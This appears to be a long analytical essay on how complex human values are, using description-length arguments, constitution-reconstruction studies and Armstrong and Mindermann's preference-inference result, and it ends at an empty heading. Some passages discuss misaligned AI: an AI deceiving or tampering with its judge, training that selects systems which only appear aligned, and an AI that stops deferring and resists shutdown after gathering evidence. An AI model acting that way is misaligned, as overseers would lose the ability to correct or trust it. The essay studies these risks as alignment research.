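The argument needs a reason to think that values are more like coin tosses than like π. A commenter on Wei Dai's post *What's wrong with simplicity of value* argues that brains hold a great deal of data and that human motives are full of accidental complications. Expecting all this to reduce to a simple summary, the commenter says, is like expecting the air in a room to collect in one corner and form a regular grid. Another commenter asks why simplicity should be rare. Much of mathematics is simple, so the argument also needs a reason to think that minds are not.

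The genome gives some support to the first commenter's view, since it is a product of the same evolutionary process and the best compressors shorten it by less than a third. But the comparison with air also supports the opposite view. Recording the position of every molecule in a room takes an enormous number of bits, whereas recording the temperature and pressure takes a few dozen. A brain could be as irregular as the air while its values were as easy to summarise as the temperature. Ruling this out requires identifying which features of the brain are its values, which can't be done by counting strings.

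### The defence of simple value

Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. They can explain the rest of Frankena's list in two ways. Some items are derived, because knowledge and friendship usually bring pleasure and people come to treat reliable means as ends. Other intuitions are mistaken, because they developed in ordinary circumstances and are unreliable in strange ones, such as a galaxy of contented brains. So when Arbital points to most people's horror at this prospect, hedonists can explain it without giving up their theory. But if evolution and habit make intuitions about freedom unreliable, hedonists need some reason to trust the intuition that pleasure is good.

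It is also unclear how short a full description of hedonism would be. A commenter in the thread on *What's wrong with simplicity of value* points out that even the simplest-looking utilitarian theories leave many questions open. These include whether two identical copies of a happy mind count twice, whether to maximise total or average happiness, and how to compare infinite worlds. Utilitarians must also decide what a pleasure is, and whether a program gets ten times as much of it by storing a bigger number. A different answer to any of these questions can completely change which future the theory recommends. The commenter adds that utilitarians haven't produced a version precise enough to program in sixty years of work, though someone else replies that they had little reason to try until recently.

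Most of these decisions add almost nothing to the length. Choosing between total and average happiness, for example, takes one bit. The definition of pleasure could add a lot. If pleasure is some simple pattern that could occur in any computer, hedonism may fit on a page. If it is whatever certain circuits in human brains do, the specification has to describe those circuits. In that case, a theory with twenty values might be only slightly longer than hedonism, because it could reuse the same description. Dai similarly observes that if human values are complex only because every precise goal is complex, they aren't much more complex than the goal of maximising pleasure.

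Dai's own argument doesn't depend on hedonism. He considers the possibility that a person's actual values are the ones they would endorse in reflective equilibrium, the state in which their principles and their judgements about particular cases agree after long thought. Much of what people now seem to value might then turn out to be mere behaviour. A commenter, borrowing an example from Yudkowsky, asks whether Dai would discard the value of boredom after enough reflection. Dai thinks he might. He feels boredom but sometimes wishes he felt it less, and he sees no clear reason to include it in a utility function. He suspects that a future without boredom seems unattractive to him mainly because he wants to appear to like a challenge. He thinks people construct preferences out of intuitions and need a reason to include each one, whereas the usual assumption is that every intuition stays in unless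 there is a reason to remove it. He concludes that the evolutionary argument is "not sufficient" to show that our values are complex.

One of his critics doubted that people would agree to lose sympathy for others, however much they reflected. Another argued that people tend to keep many of their values, because somebody who loves their children or enjoys variety will use those attachments to judge any proposal to discard them. The response was that people can hold on to false beliefs in the same way, and that this doesn't justify keeping them.

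Another reply to Dai is that the usual argument for simplicity applies to facts, not values. The mathematics largely supports this, because the simplicity prior's guarantee is about predictions, and no later observation shows that a utility function was wrong. The reply therefore removes one of Dai's reasons to expect simple values, but it gives no reason to expect complex ones.

Reflection may not lead everyone to the same values. One commenter said he would begin by strengthening his safeguards against simplifying his values, while Dai would begin by weakening his. The values they end up with could have descriptions of very different lengths. The complexity of human values would then depend on the person and on how they reflect.

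### Being ready to commit

If Dai's values are simple, he might discover them within a few decades and write them directly into an AI, and an indirect specification such as coherent extrapolated volition would no longer be the obvious plan. A commenter replied that until Dai discovers them, his knowledge of his values is still complicated, and that this knowledge is all he could give a machine.

A reader commenting on Arbital's article takes this thought further, and considers only whether what people want is so simple, and they are so sure of it, that they are ready to commit irrevocably to a particular specification in the near future. The reader thinks it more or less obvious that they are not, and that they still would not be if every human were certain of wanting only as much diamond as possible. On this view, it makes little practical difference whether the unknown specification fills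 a page or a library.

The reply on the same page is that length matters for modest tasks too. If people could simply and reliably tell good results from catastrophes on ordinary jobs, and were unsure only about humanity's long-term future, they could use an AI that carried out limited instructions and postpone the larger question. But if nobody can specify "paint all the cars pink" without risking galaxies full of pink cars, the difficulty arises immediately. In the thread on Dai's post, someone made the same argument about an AI that fetches a cheeseburger without harming the neighbour's dog. Dai suggested penalising every significant effect that crosses some boundary, apart from the cheeseburger. His rule is short, but much of the difficulty then lies in defining "significant".

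### Where the dispute leaves information behind

Arbital concedes that nobody can establish the thesis without first settling on a metaethics, an account of what moral claims are about and what makes them true. If moral claims are about the motives and judgements people have now, brains and behaviour are direct evidence, and it seems very likely that the shortest description would be longer than a page. If they are about what people would endorse after reflection, the answer depends on reflection that nobody has carried out. If they are about facts independent of human minds, psychology is only indirect evidence, and the correct description could be as short as a law of physics.

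Someone can also accept that human values are complex and still think that ethics is simple. An older LessWrong entry on the thesis notes that one can coherently hold that only a manageable subset of values is morally relevant. A person's taste in music might be one of their values without being a moral matter. But an AI that pursued only the morally relevant values could abolish music, unless one of those values was to let people have what they like. That value would be short to state only because it refers to people for the details of what they like, which makes the specification indirect.

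The remaining disagreement can be illustrated with minimum description length, a method that chooses the theory with the lowest total of bits needed to state it and bits needed to correct its errors. As an invented example, suppose that a researcher records 10,000 yes-or-no moral judgements. Hedonism takes 500 bits to state and predicts 90 per cent of them. Correcting its errors takes about 0.47 bits per judgement, so the total is roughly 5,200 bits. A rival theory adds twelve more principles at 200 bits each and predicts 98 per cent. It takes 2,900 bits to state and about 1,400 to correct, for a total of about 4,300, so the method would choose the longer theory on data like these. A hedonist could accept these figures and remain a hedonist, because the method finds the best description of people's judgements, and the hedonist believes that about a thousand of those judgements are wrong.

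## How much must be said to a reader who already knows a great deal

The 500 bits allotted to hedonism in the last example are enough only for a reader who already knows what pleasure is and can recognise it, and a blank machine would need far more. Every estimate of a goal's length includes an assumption like this about the reader, and the assumption can affect the figure more than the goal does. In conditional complexity notation, K(v) is the length of a value specification v from scratch, and K(v|y) is its length for a reader that already has y.

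### A short wish for a well-informed genie

Yudkowsky argued in his 2007 essay on wishes that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality, but he allowed for a genie that shares all of a person's criteria of judgement. The person can safely tell such a genie, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for," though the essay's mindless Outcome Pump could do nothing with that wish. The sentence has 43 characters, or 43 to 86 bits at one to two bits per character.

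The short wish works because the genie already has the morality. If y is the genie's set of criteria, K(v|y) is tiny, but the inequality

K(v) ≤ K(y) + K(v|y) + c

also contains K(y), which may be enormous. When a short instruction works, the instruction and the recipient together contain the values. That leaves open whether the values would be long or short on their own.

Suppose a recipient stores a record of a million coin tosses and a program that generates the binary digits of π. Short instructions, "print the tosses" and "print a million digits of π", are then enough to get either output. A recipient with neither the record nor the program would need about a million bits to produce the tosses, but very few to produce the digits.

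A long conditional description would be more informative. A recipient can always ignore what it has, so

K(v|y) ≤ K(v) + c.

If a reader who already knows a great deal about people still needed a million bits to specify human values, specifying them from scratch would take at least about a million bits. A short description for that reader, however, is compatible with both simple and complex values.

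Recipients differ in what they have. A dictionary defines "cruel" using other words. A large record of human life, such as a library, adds many examples of people calling things cruel, but a machine would still have to work out from them what the word covers. A trained language model has already done much of that work. In principle this makes little difference to K, because a training program can turn the record into the model:

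K(v | record) ≤ K(v | model) + K(model | record) + c.

The middle term on the right is at most the length of the training program and its settings, perhaps a hundred kilobytes. But K ignores running time, and training a large model takes months on thousands of processors. So someone who needs an answer this week has good reason to count the model, as well as the record, as part of what the recipient has.

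### When a rule is worth its length

A two-part code, in which the sender sends a rule and then corrections to it, can show how much the receiver's knowledge matters. In the version Shaw and colleagues analyse, both sender and receiver start with the inputs, so the sender has to send only the labels. For preferences, the inputs are questions and the labels are a person's answers.

Suppose someone has answered 10,000 yes-or-no questions of the form "Is A better than B?" Without a rule, the answers take 10,000 bits. Now suppose a rule predicts 80 per cent of them. The sender states the rule and then tells the receiver which predictions to reverse. If the errors follow no pattern, the best code for the corrections takes

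10,000 × (0.8 · log(1/0.8) + 0.2 · log(1/0.2)) ≈ 7,220 bits.

The rule saves about 2,780 bits, so it pays only if the sender can state it in fewer bits than that.

The rules worth sending for the same 10,000 answers are very different depending on what the recipient already knows. A blank machine needs them as code, and 2,780 bits is about 350 bytes, or seven lines. It is hard to imagine seven lines that could recognise a broken promise. For a reader of English, 2,780 bits is enough for 230 to 460 words, or about a page of moral principles. A reader who knows Maria well may need only "answer as Maria would", and would probably make fewer errors too.

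The maximum worthwhile length of a rule also grows with the amount of data. At 80 per cent accuracy, a rule saves about 0.28 bits per answer, so a hundred answers justify a rule of at most 28 bits, while a million justify one of up to 278,000 bits, or 35 kilobytes. A very short rule may therefore give the lowest total only because the sample was small.

If the sender also had to send the reader's knowledge, almost no set of preference data would be large enough to offset the extra bits. A language model with ten billion weights of 16 bits each takes 160 billion bits to send uncompressed. At a saving of 0.28 bits per answer, offsetting that would take almost 600 billion answers. People can leave the model's bits out of such calculations only because somebody has already built it for other purposes.

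### Thirty principles and a model to apply them

Researchers have tried to compress real preferences in a similar way. Their data come from people who pick the better of two answers by language models. Developers use these choices to train and rank models. In a training method called constitutional AI, a written list of principles, the constitution, guides the feedback a model receives. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed this process by looking for the list of at most n principles that best let a language model reconstruct choices people had already made.

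Their program first prompts a language model for principles that might explain individual choices, such as "select the more polite output". It merges near-duplicates and has the model apply each remaining principle to the comparisons. It then scores each principle by its number of correct verdicts minus incorrect ones, and the highest-scoring principles make up the constitution.

One test used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. In each of six runs, the program derived a constitution from 65 comparisons and the researchers tested it on 65 others. With the original labels, OpenAI's model GPT-4o did about as well without the constitution as with it, so the constitution gave this reader almost no new information. The researchers then flipped every label, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. GPT-4o's choices matched 27 per cent of the flipped labels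 without a constitution, and 66 per cent with one derived from flipped labels.

A much shorter message would have done better. Reversing GPT-4o's own answers would match about 73 per cent of the flipped labels, and a reader who knows that the labels are either normal or flipped needs only one bit to learn which. Findeis and colleagues included a reversed annotator of this kind among their baselines. They also found that the constitutions for the flipped labels helped GPT-4o but not an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did no better than chance with them.

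They also derived three principles for each of two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. The principles improved the model's agreement with the user they came from but not with the other user. This suggests that a short text can capture something specific to one person, although the researchers had too little data to test the principles on new choices. The principles don't compress the choices, however. The two users had made 9 and 12 choices, so each user's set contains at most 12 bits, whereas three ten-word principles take around 180 bits.

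Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, examined how much such a list leaves to its reader. They used three datasets and six sets of models, chose 30 principles in each case, and tested them on comparisons they had held back. In one method, a language model read the whole list and chose an answer. In another, the model voted on each principle separately and the majority decided. The researchers also tried refining the principles by discarding weak ones early and rewriting mediocre ones in the light of cases where they had succeeded or failed. These are the average results:

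| | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the list: matches people's choices | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote: matches people's choices | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The two methods agree with each other | 73.4% | 78.4% |

Guessing would match half of people's choices, so recording each choice without the principles takes 1 bit. With principles that are 65.5 per cent accurate, the corrections take about 0.93 bits per choice, a saving of only 0.07 bits. Thirty principles of ten words each take at least 1,800 bits, so they would need more than 25,000 choices to save as many bits as they add. Findeis and colleagues used about 13,000 comparisons from the same three sources when they looked for biases, and on data of that size a constitution like this would add more bits than it saved. Its advantage is that people can read it, which was the researchers' main aim.

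The third of choices that the principles fail to predict may be noise from people who were tired or indifferent, or it may reflect stable preferences too fine for 30 principles to capture. If it is mostly noise, 30 principles may already capture most of what all the choices reveal about people's preferences. Researchers could find out by asking the same people the same questions again and measuring how often their answers change.

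The disagreement between the two methods indicates how much the reader contributes. With the original principles, someone who already had the majority vote's answers could still need up to 0.84 bits per choice to specify the answers of the model that read the list. The principles don't specify which takes priority when two conflict, or how much context should matter, so the reader has to decide. Clifford and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a constitution together with whatever applies it. Different models also read the same principle differently, so the thirty principles specify a somewhat different goal for each model. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a comparison, they agreed 73 per cent of the time on which answer it favoured, compared with a baseline of 80.5 per cent within a single model.

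Even a perfect summary of these choices might not describe anyone's values. On two of the datasets, Findeis and colleagues found that a rule to prefer the "overly lengthy" answer matched about 57 per cent of the choices to which it applied, though few people would say they value long-windedness. The researchers also note that several constitutions may fit the same choices equally well, and that a good fit doesn't show that people used those principles when they chose.

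### Published constitutions and small adapters

Companies also write such documents by hand. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. Each is tens of thousands of words long. A document of 25,000 words has about 150,000 characters. At one to two bits per character, it contains between 150,000 and 300,000 bits, or 19 to 38 kilobytes, which is less than a ten-thousandth the size of the compressed human genome.

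This figure is at best a bound on the conditional complexity of the intended behaviour, given a model that can read the document. The reader has to supply the meanings of words such as "honest" and "harm", and those meanings may contain most of the information. Developers also train their models on many examples and other kinds of feedback, so the trained weights may contain information about good conduct that isn't in the document. To isolate the document's contribution, someone could train two models in the same way, except that only one is trained on the document, and compare how often each behaves as the document's authors intended. These documents also describe the conduct of an assistant, which is only a small part of what their authors value.

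A change to a model's weights can be about as compact as a constitution. Shaw and colleagues note that work on compressing neural networks inspired LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. This method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a table of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, the smallest adapter is the product of one column and one row. The table has 25 million numbers, while the column and row together have 10,000, or 160,000 bits at 16 bits per number. Engineers routinely use adapters, most of them larger than this, to change a model's tone or expertise.

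The size of an adapter is an upper bound on K(new behaviour | original model), and the adapter is useless without that exact model. Its size also doesn't show which of the two behaviours is more complex, because subtracting the adapter restores the original. If a 160,000-bit adapter could make a considerate model callous, subtracting it would make the model considerate again. A small adapter that works is mainly a sign that the network already contained most of what both behaviours require.

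### What Barnett and Yudkowsky disagree about

Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that language models had made part of the alignment problem, which he called value identification, easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected. Value identification requires a function that people can consult about any outcome and that judges the outcome about as accurately as an ordinary person would. An AI could understand human values without providing such a function, because it could lie or stay silent. Even a perfect function would not make an AI care about maximising it.

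Barnett thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was probably on the way to providing an adequate function of this kind. People could ask it whether an outcome was good, and its answers were approaching an average human's. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AIs to be unable to understand them. But he cited a 2016 paper in which MIRI's Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". He suspected that MIRI had expected machines to understand language only just before they reached human-level general intelligence, which would have been too late to help. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to become so good at language so early.

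In terms of description length, Barnett's evidence concerns K(v|y), where y is GPT-4. A question such as "How good would this outcome be for people?" takes between 50 and 100 bits. Human values could still be very complex, and Barnett doesn't dispute that they are. He thinks their complexity mainly shows that an AI has to learn them, because nobody can write them out by hand. MIRI drew the same conclusion in its 2017 technical agenda.

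In a note of May 2024, Yudkowsky insists that his essay was about the complexity of what a machine must want, not about what it could understand. He is right about the mathematics. K(v) doesn't depend on what anyone has built, so GPT-4's release didn't change it. But K(v | the machines available) fell, probably by a very large amount.

The two claims are therefore compatible, and the dispute is over which quantity matters to someone building an AI. Designers who had to write a hundred-megabyte specification themselves could make a mistake anywhere in it. If a model already contains the information, they only have to connect the AI's motives to the model's judgement, and the complexity of the values adds little to their work. This favours Barnett on the narrower issue of writing the goal down.

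However, the connection has to exist in the physical world. An AI that seeks a high score from a judge could improve the outcomes the judge evaluates, but it could also deceive the judge or tamper with the computer the judge runs on. The short instruction "maximise the judge's score" doesn't distinguish between these methods. Designers need something closer to "bring about what the judge would approve of if it were fully informed and nobody had interfered with it", which is perhaps a hundred bits longer in English. Barnett left open the separate problem of what would make an AI adopt this goal instead of the shorter one.

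They may also disagree about how good the function has to be. Barnett defends the standard of ordinary human judgement by pointing out that Yudkowsky's essay refers to the judgements "you would make", not those of an ideal person. That is a fair reading, but the Outcome Pump searches all possible futures for the one with the highest score, and a function's agreement with an average person on familiar questions is weak evidence of how well it would judge futures no one has considered.

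A year later, Barnett restated his view in terms of behaviour. He wrote that around 2015, people working on AI safety often imagined that an AI would follow a slightly flawed goal literally and to an extreme, whereas language models usually do what their users mean. One reviewer of his essay agreed that people in the field had changed their minds, recalling that in 2007 they had thought it impossible to extract even approximate human values safely into a convenient format. Another reviewer rejected Yudkowsky's account of his own essay and still read it as a parable about AI.

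### Pointing at a concept the model already has

If a trained model already has a concept of human values, designers need only enough bits to point at it. Wentworth (2020) argues in *Alignment By Default* that the hard part is pointing to human values, not learning them. He imagines a computer model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. The model contains all the information about their values, but nobody could use those values as a target without instructions for finding them among the molecules. Finding the trees in a molecular model of a forest would also require instructions.

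Neural networks are easier to work with than molecular simulations. Researchers have found networks in which a single neuron, or a single direction in the activity of a few neurons, responds to trees. Wentworth thinks this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to distant things and leaves out details such as the position of each cell. A network with limited capacity has to rely on such summaries to make predictions. He gave about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would also represent human values in a simple way. He was less sure about values than about trees, because values are a property of people, much as a branching pattern is a property of a tree.

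If Wentworth is right, pointing takes few bits. Choosing one concept from a numbered list of a million takes 20. If the concept is a patternless direction among 5,000 neurons, recording it with 16 bits per neuron takes 80,000, but a rough pointer is much shorter. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for identical ones. Specifying a direction with a similarity of 0.9 to the right one takes about

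−½ · 5,000 · log(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 6,000 bits,

or 750 bytes.

Knowing which bits to send is therefore likely to be harder than sending enough of them. A model might have separate concepts for what people say they value, what they choose, what they would endorse after reflection, and what the people who label its training data approve of. Ten bits are enough to pick one out of a thousand such candidates. But if two candidates disagree in only one case in 10,000, a designer would have to examine about 10,000 random cases, on average, to find a disagreement, and would then have to know which candidate was right. Wentworth adds that nobody knows what kind of object to look for in the network, so people might not recognise the concept of human values even if they found it.

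Wentworth therefore considers whether further training could find the pointer. Suppose a network has formed a concept of human values by learning to predict the world, and developers then train it on data about what people want. The network could easily fit the data by using its existing concept, but it would fit them even better by modelling the process that produced them, such as raters choosing between answers. The data would have to be good enough to favour human values but too poor to reveal how the developers collected them, and Wentworth warns that such data may not exist.

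A two-part code can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose that, in the network's own terms, "human values" takes 50 bits more to express than "what sounds polite", and "what the raters will approve of" takes 350 bits more than "what sounds polite". Politeness predicts 80 per cent of the labels, human values predict 95 per cent, and the raters' approval predicts all of them. Correcting the wrong predictions then takes 0.72, 0.29 and 0 bits per label. Politeness gives the lowest total for fewer than about 115 labels, human values for between about 115 and 1,050, and the raters' approval for any larger number.

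If human values took 200 extra bits instead of 50, they would have the lowest total only between about 460 and 520 labels. A goal's length can therefore affect what a system learns even when every candidate is short, but only its length relative to the other candidates matters. If the network needed fewer bits to express the raters' approval than to express human values, human values would never have the lowest total.

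Wentworth gave this second stage a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working, even if the network represents human values simply, and the whole path about a 10 per cent chance in the short term. He thought the most likely failure was that developers would select systems that appear to do what people want. These are one researcher's guesses from 2020. The quality of later models' moral judgements supports his optimism about the first stage but is much weaker evidence about the second, since a model can describe a goal well without pursuing it.

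Arbital's article on *updated deference* considers a pointer that uses evidence from outside the model. A meta-utility function, ΔU, takes all the evidence that an AI can collect and returns the true value function V. This gives

K(V | evidence) ≤ K(ΔU) + c,

and because the AI collects the evidence itself, designers would only have to write ΔU. The article considers it plausible that ΔU could be much shorter than V. As of 2017, however, critics had quickly rejected every formal proposal for such a function.

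An error in ΔU would be hard to correct later. Suppose an AI is unsure which of three utility functions is right but believes that people know. It has a reason to let them shut it down, because their decision to do so would be evidence that it is pursuing the wrong function. But it could do better, by its own standards, if it first learned everything it could by watching people. After that it would have no reason to defer to them, and it would pursue whatever ΔU returned. More evidence wouldn't correct a faulty ΔU, because ΔU determines how the AI interprets the evidence. If the AI can predict that it will reach this point, it may resist being shut down from the start.

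## Inferring what someone wants by preferring short explanations

A meta-utility function such as ΔU needs a rule for turning evidence into values. One very short rule is to observe what people do, find the shortest explanation of it, and adopt the goal in that explanation. This rule applies Occam's razor, the preference for short explanations, which works well in science. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it doesn't work for goals, because some of the shortest explanations of a person's behaviour contain goals the person doesn't have.

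### One policy, many explanations

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out a reward function from behaviour. Most methods assume that people choose the best action, or that they err at random and make serious errors less often. But people also err systematically. Someone who always underestimates how long a job takes will miss one deadline after another, and a method that allows only for random errors may attribute this to a preference for missing deadlines.

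Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume nothing about what kind of errors people make. They split a person's policy π into a reward function R, which gives each action in each state a number from −1 to 1, and a planner p, which turns reward functions into policies and contains all the person's biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so watching for longer can't help.

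Two states and two actions are enough to show the problem. A woman has a tin of biscuits, which is either closed or open, and she can eat a biscuit or leave it. She leaves the biscuits when the tin is closed and eats one when it is open. Suppose that she really wants to avoid biscuits but can't resist when she sees them. At least five pairs are compatible with her behaviour:

| Pair | Tin closed: reward for leaving / eating | Tin open: reward for leaving / eating | What the planner does |
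|---|---|---|---|
| True | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | Picks the higher reward if the tin is closed, eats if it is open |
| True, negated | −1 / +1 | −1 / +1 | Picks the lower reward if the tin is closed, eats if it is open |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Leaves if the tin is closed and eats if it is open, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Picks the higher immediate reward |
| Double negative | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Picks the lower immediate reward |

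An AI trying to help her would act differently depending on which reward function it adopted. With the true one it would hide the tin, and with the negated one it would feed her biscuits. With the indifferent pair it would have no reason to do anything. With the greedy pair it would keep her habits exactly as they are, and with the double negative it would reverse them.

These five are a small sample. If rewards can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are 81 reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four possible policies to each of them, so there are 4^81 planners. For any given reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners produce the woman's policy. If all planners are equally likely, her behaviour therefore doesn't change the probability of any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever an AI does, its loss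 is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that her behaviour can't rule out.

Most of the 4^81 planners are patternless tables that each take about 162 bits to specify. A simplicity prior gives these planners very little weight, so it might seem to solve the problem.

### Why the wrong pairs are short

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and double-negative pairs degenerate. To show that these pairs have short programs, they first restrict the programming language, because someone could rig a language to give any pair a one-bit name. Their condition concerns four conversions, each of which starts from a pair (p, R):

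1. Compute the policy p(R), and output the planner that always returns this policy, together with a reward of zero everywhere.
2. Compute p(R), and output the greedy planner, together with a reward of 1 for each action that follows p(R) and 0 for every other action.
3. Do the same as in conversion 2, then negate both the planner and the reward function.
4. Output (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative.

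A language is c-reasonable if none of these conversions raises the complexity of a pair by more than c bits. The conversions only involve applying a function, finding the largest number in a list and changing signs, so c should be small in any ordinary language.

The proof for the degenerate pairs is short:

1. Among all the pairs compatible with π, take one with the lowest complexity, and call that complexity m.
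2. Because this pair produces π, conversions 1, 2 and 3 turn it into the indifferent, greedy and double-negative pairs for π.
3. Each conversion adds at most c bits, so each degenerate pair has a complexity of at most m + c.
4. The degenerate pairs are also compatible with π, so none of them has a complexity below m.

It follows that

m ≤ K(degenerate pair) ≤ m + c.

The result for negation follows from conversion 4 alone. Let (p₁, R₁) be the true pair. Its negation, (−p₁, −R₁), is also compatible with π because the two sign changes cancel. The conversion gives K(−p₁, −R₁) ≤ K(p₁, R₁) + c. Applying the conversion to the negated pair restores the original, so the inequality also holds in the other direction, and the two complexities differ by at most c.

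The proofs are sound, but a difference of c bits can matter a lot. If each minus sign took ten bits, the negated pair would be 20 bits longer than the true one, and the simplicity prior would make it about a million times less probable. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) warned that this constant c could be large and asked for an upper bound, but the final version doesn't give one.

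But that advantage depends on the language. Economists usually describe people as maximising utility, while engineers often describe machines as minimising cost. A language with a built-in instruction for finding the smallest number, but none for finding the largest, could make the negated pair shorter. No amount of data can offset this effect, because all compatible pairs predict exactly the same behaviour.

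Penalising running time doesn't remove the degenerate pairs either. The indifferent planner takes about as long to run as the policy itself. The greedy planner is slower because it has to check every action against the policy, but Levin's measure counts only the logarithm of the running time, so checking 1,000 actions adds about ten bits. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a planner that avoids even this by reading the reward function's source code, recognising that it consists of a policy inside a wrapper, and running the policy once.

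### Is the true pair longer?

The proofs so far leave open the possibility that the true pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't even close to the shortest (Conjecture 9). They support this with qualitative arguments because a proof would need a definition of a "reasonable" pair, which they say is missing.

They argue that a reasonable pair must contain a huge amount of detail about people's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A full description of the planner must state how strong this effect is for each person and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Regret, the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward a person gets, is one way to measure such errors. The true pair for the woman with the biscuits gives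 her a regret of 0 when the tin is closed and 2 when it is open. The greedy pair gives 0 in both states, and the double negative gives 1 in both. The contrast is slight with only two states, but for a real person the true pair must give the right figure for every situation, while the degenerate pairs give the same figure everywhere.

They also argue that someone's policy isn't enough to determine this detail. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. People's reports of their own values can even depend on the order of the questions. A particular split between planner and reward would therefore contain information about the person who made it as well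 as the person whose behaviour it describes.

Philosophers and economists have long studied rationality without finding a simple procedure that extracts preferences from behaviour. Economists can assume that people want whatever they choose, but this treats every failure as intended.

### The same argument applied to physics

Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that these arguments would also count against finding the laws of physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, with laws L and initial conditions C such that L(C) = E. Degenerate pairs also satisfy this equation, such as an empty void with the law "E happens", or the whole of E as the initial conditions with a law that does nothing. Both pairs are only slightly longer than the shortest pair, by the same proof.

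The difference matters because people use laws to answer questions about things that didn't happen. If someone asks what would have followed from posting nuclear launch codes on the internet, the law "E happens" implies that nothing would have changed. The three arguments for Conjecture 9 also seem to apply to physics. The laws and initial conditions are complicated, they contain information about counterfactuals that a list of events lacks, and physicists haven't finished finding them. Yet many people trust that the right laws can in principle be found using Occam's razor.

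Kokotajlo's main objection is that Armstrong and Mindermann compare the wrong things. The true pair may be very complex, but so is the policy, which a large and messy brain produces. The question is whether the true pair is longer than the shortest program for the policy. A standard theorem about K makes this precise. If π* is the shortest program for π, then, up to a constant,

K(p₁, R₁) = K(π) + K(p₁, R₁ | π*).

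The shortest compatible pair has a complexity of about K(π), so the last term is how much longer the true pair is than the shortest one. According to Conjecture 9, this term is large. Kokotajlo calls the opposite possibility, that the shortest way to generate the policy uses the true pair, the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. In that case π* already contains the planner and the reward function, and a few bits are enough to extract them. The degenerate pairs would then be longer than the true pair, because their shortest programs would contain the true pair.

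The formula shows that he is right about the argument from complexity, since a large K(p₁, R₁) doesn't imply a large gap. The argument from disagreement is harder to dismiss. If people who fully understood someone's behaviour could still reasonably disagree about which parts of it were mistakes, π* wouldn't contain the answer. But the people in the studies had seen only a little behaviour and knew nothing about the brain that produced it, which may be why they disagreed.

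Armstrong answered with an analogy to compressed files. One file unpacks into a picture, and another unpacks into the same picture and a second, complicated one. The second file must be larger unless the second picture is easy to derive from the first. In this analogy, the policy is the first picture and the catalogue of biases is the second. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes what it is meant to prove, because the biases might be easy to derive from the policy. Armstrong accepted that they might be, but took the lack of any known simple derivation as evidence that they are not. This evidence is weak, since short programs can be very hard to find.

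Armstrong also rejected the analogy with physics. Physicists with unlimited data and reasoning power could predict everything, which corresponds to knowing a person's whole policy, but somebody would still have to decide which parts of that policy are preferences. A commenter attributed the difference to the number of examples available. The same laws turn each state of the universe into the next, so its history contains an enormous number of examples of what the laws do. A person's planner works on only one reward function, so a policy provides a single example. Data about many people could help if they share the same biases but want different things. Even then, the proofs apply to everyone's policies taken together, so degenerate explanations would remain within c bits of the shortest.

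### Does the brain contain a reward function?

Another participant in the discussion doubted that people have a reward function in their heads that drives what they do. If they don't, the shortest program for a person's policy need not divide into a planner and a reward, and the shortest planner-reward pair will probably be degenerate or strange. Kokotajlo agreed that this was possible, though he saw no argument for it in the paper. He expected that better theories of the brain would describe many components, and that people would have to debate which of them an AI should respect and which it should try to improve on. Partly for this reason, he suspected that Occam's razor was insufficient after all.

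He also gave a case where people do seem to use it. A man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little, makes sure that others notice, and never checks whether his gifts help. One explanation is that he does care, but several separate biases affect how he acts. A shorter one is that he wants to look generous. Most observers would prefer the shorter explanation. But they have already ruled out planners that reverse or ignore his goals, and are comparing two explanations in which he is fairly good at getting what he wants. Simplicity can help to choose between goals once something else has limited the planners.

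It is less clear that simplicity can limit the planners. Armstrong conceded that two bits would be enough to exclude the degenerate pairs, but he expected others that were nearly as bad to take their place. His paper with Mindermann gives the example of a pair that is indifferent in some states and greedy in others, which would be allowed even if the rules forbade any pair with a trivial planner or a trivial reward function. In the biscuit case, the planner always leaves the biscuits when the tin is closed and picks the higher reward when it is open, and the only reward is 1 for eating from an open tin. Armstrong thought that by the time someone had excluded all such pairs, they would have specified the right one by hand.

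Even the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis wouldn't fully solve this problem. A pair ten bits longer than the true one gets about a thousandth of its weight, so a thousand such pairs together would have about the same weight as the true pair. The proved part of the result still holds, so length alone can't favour the true pair over a degenerate one by more than c bits, however much behaviour anyone observes. The claim that length strongly favours the degenerate pairs remains a conjecture, and its plausibility depends on how the brain works.

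### How many bits the missing assumptions take

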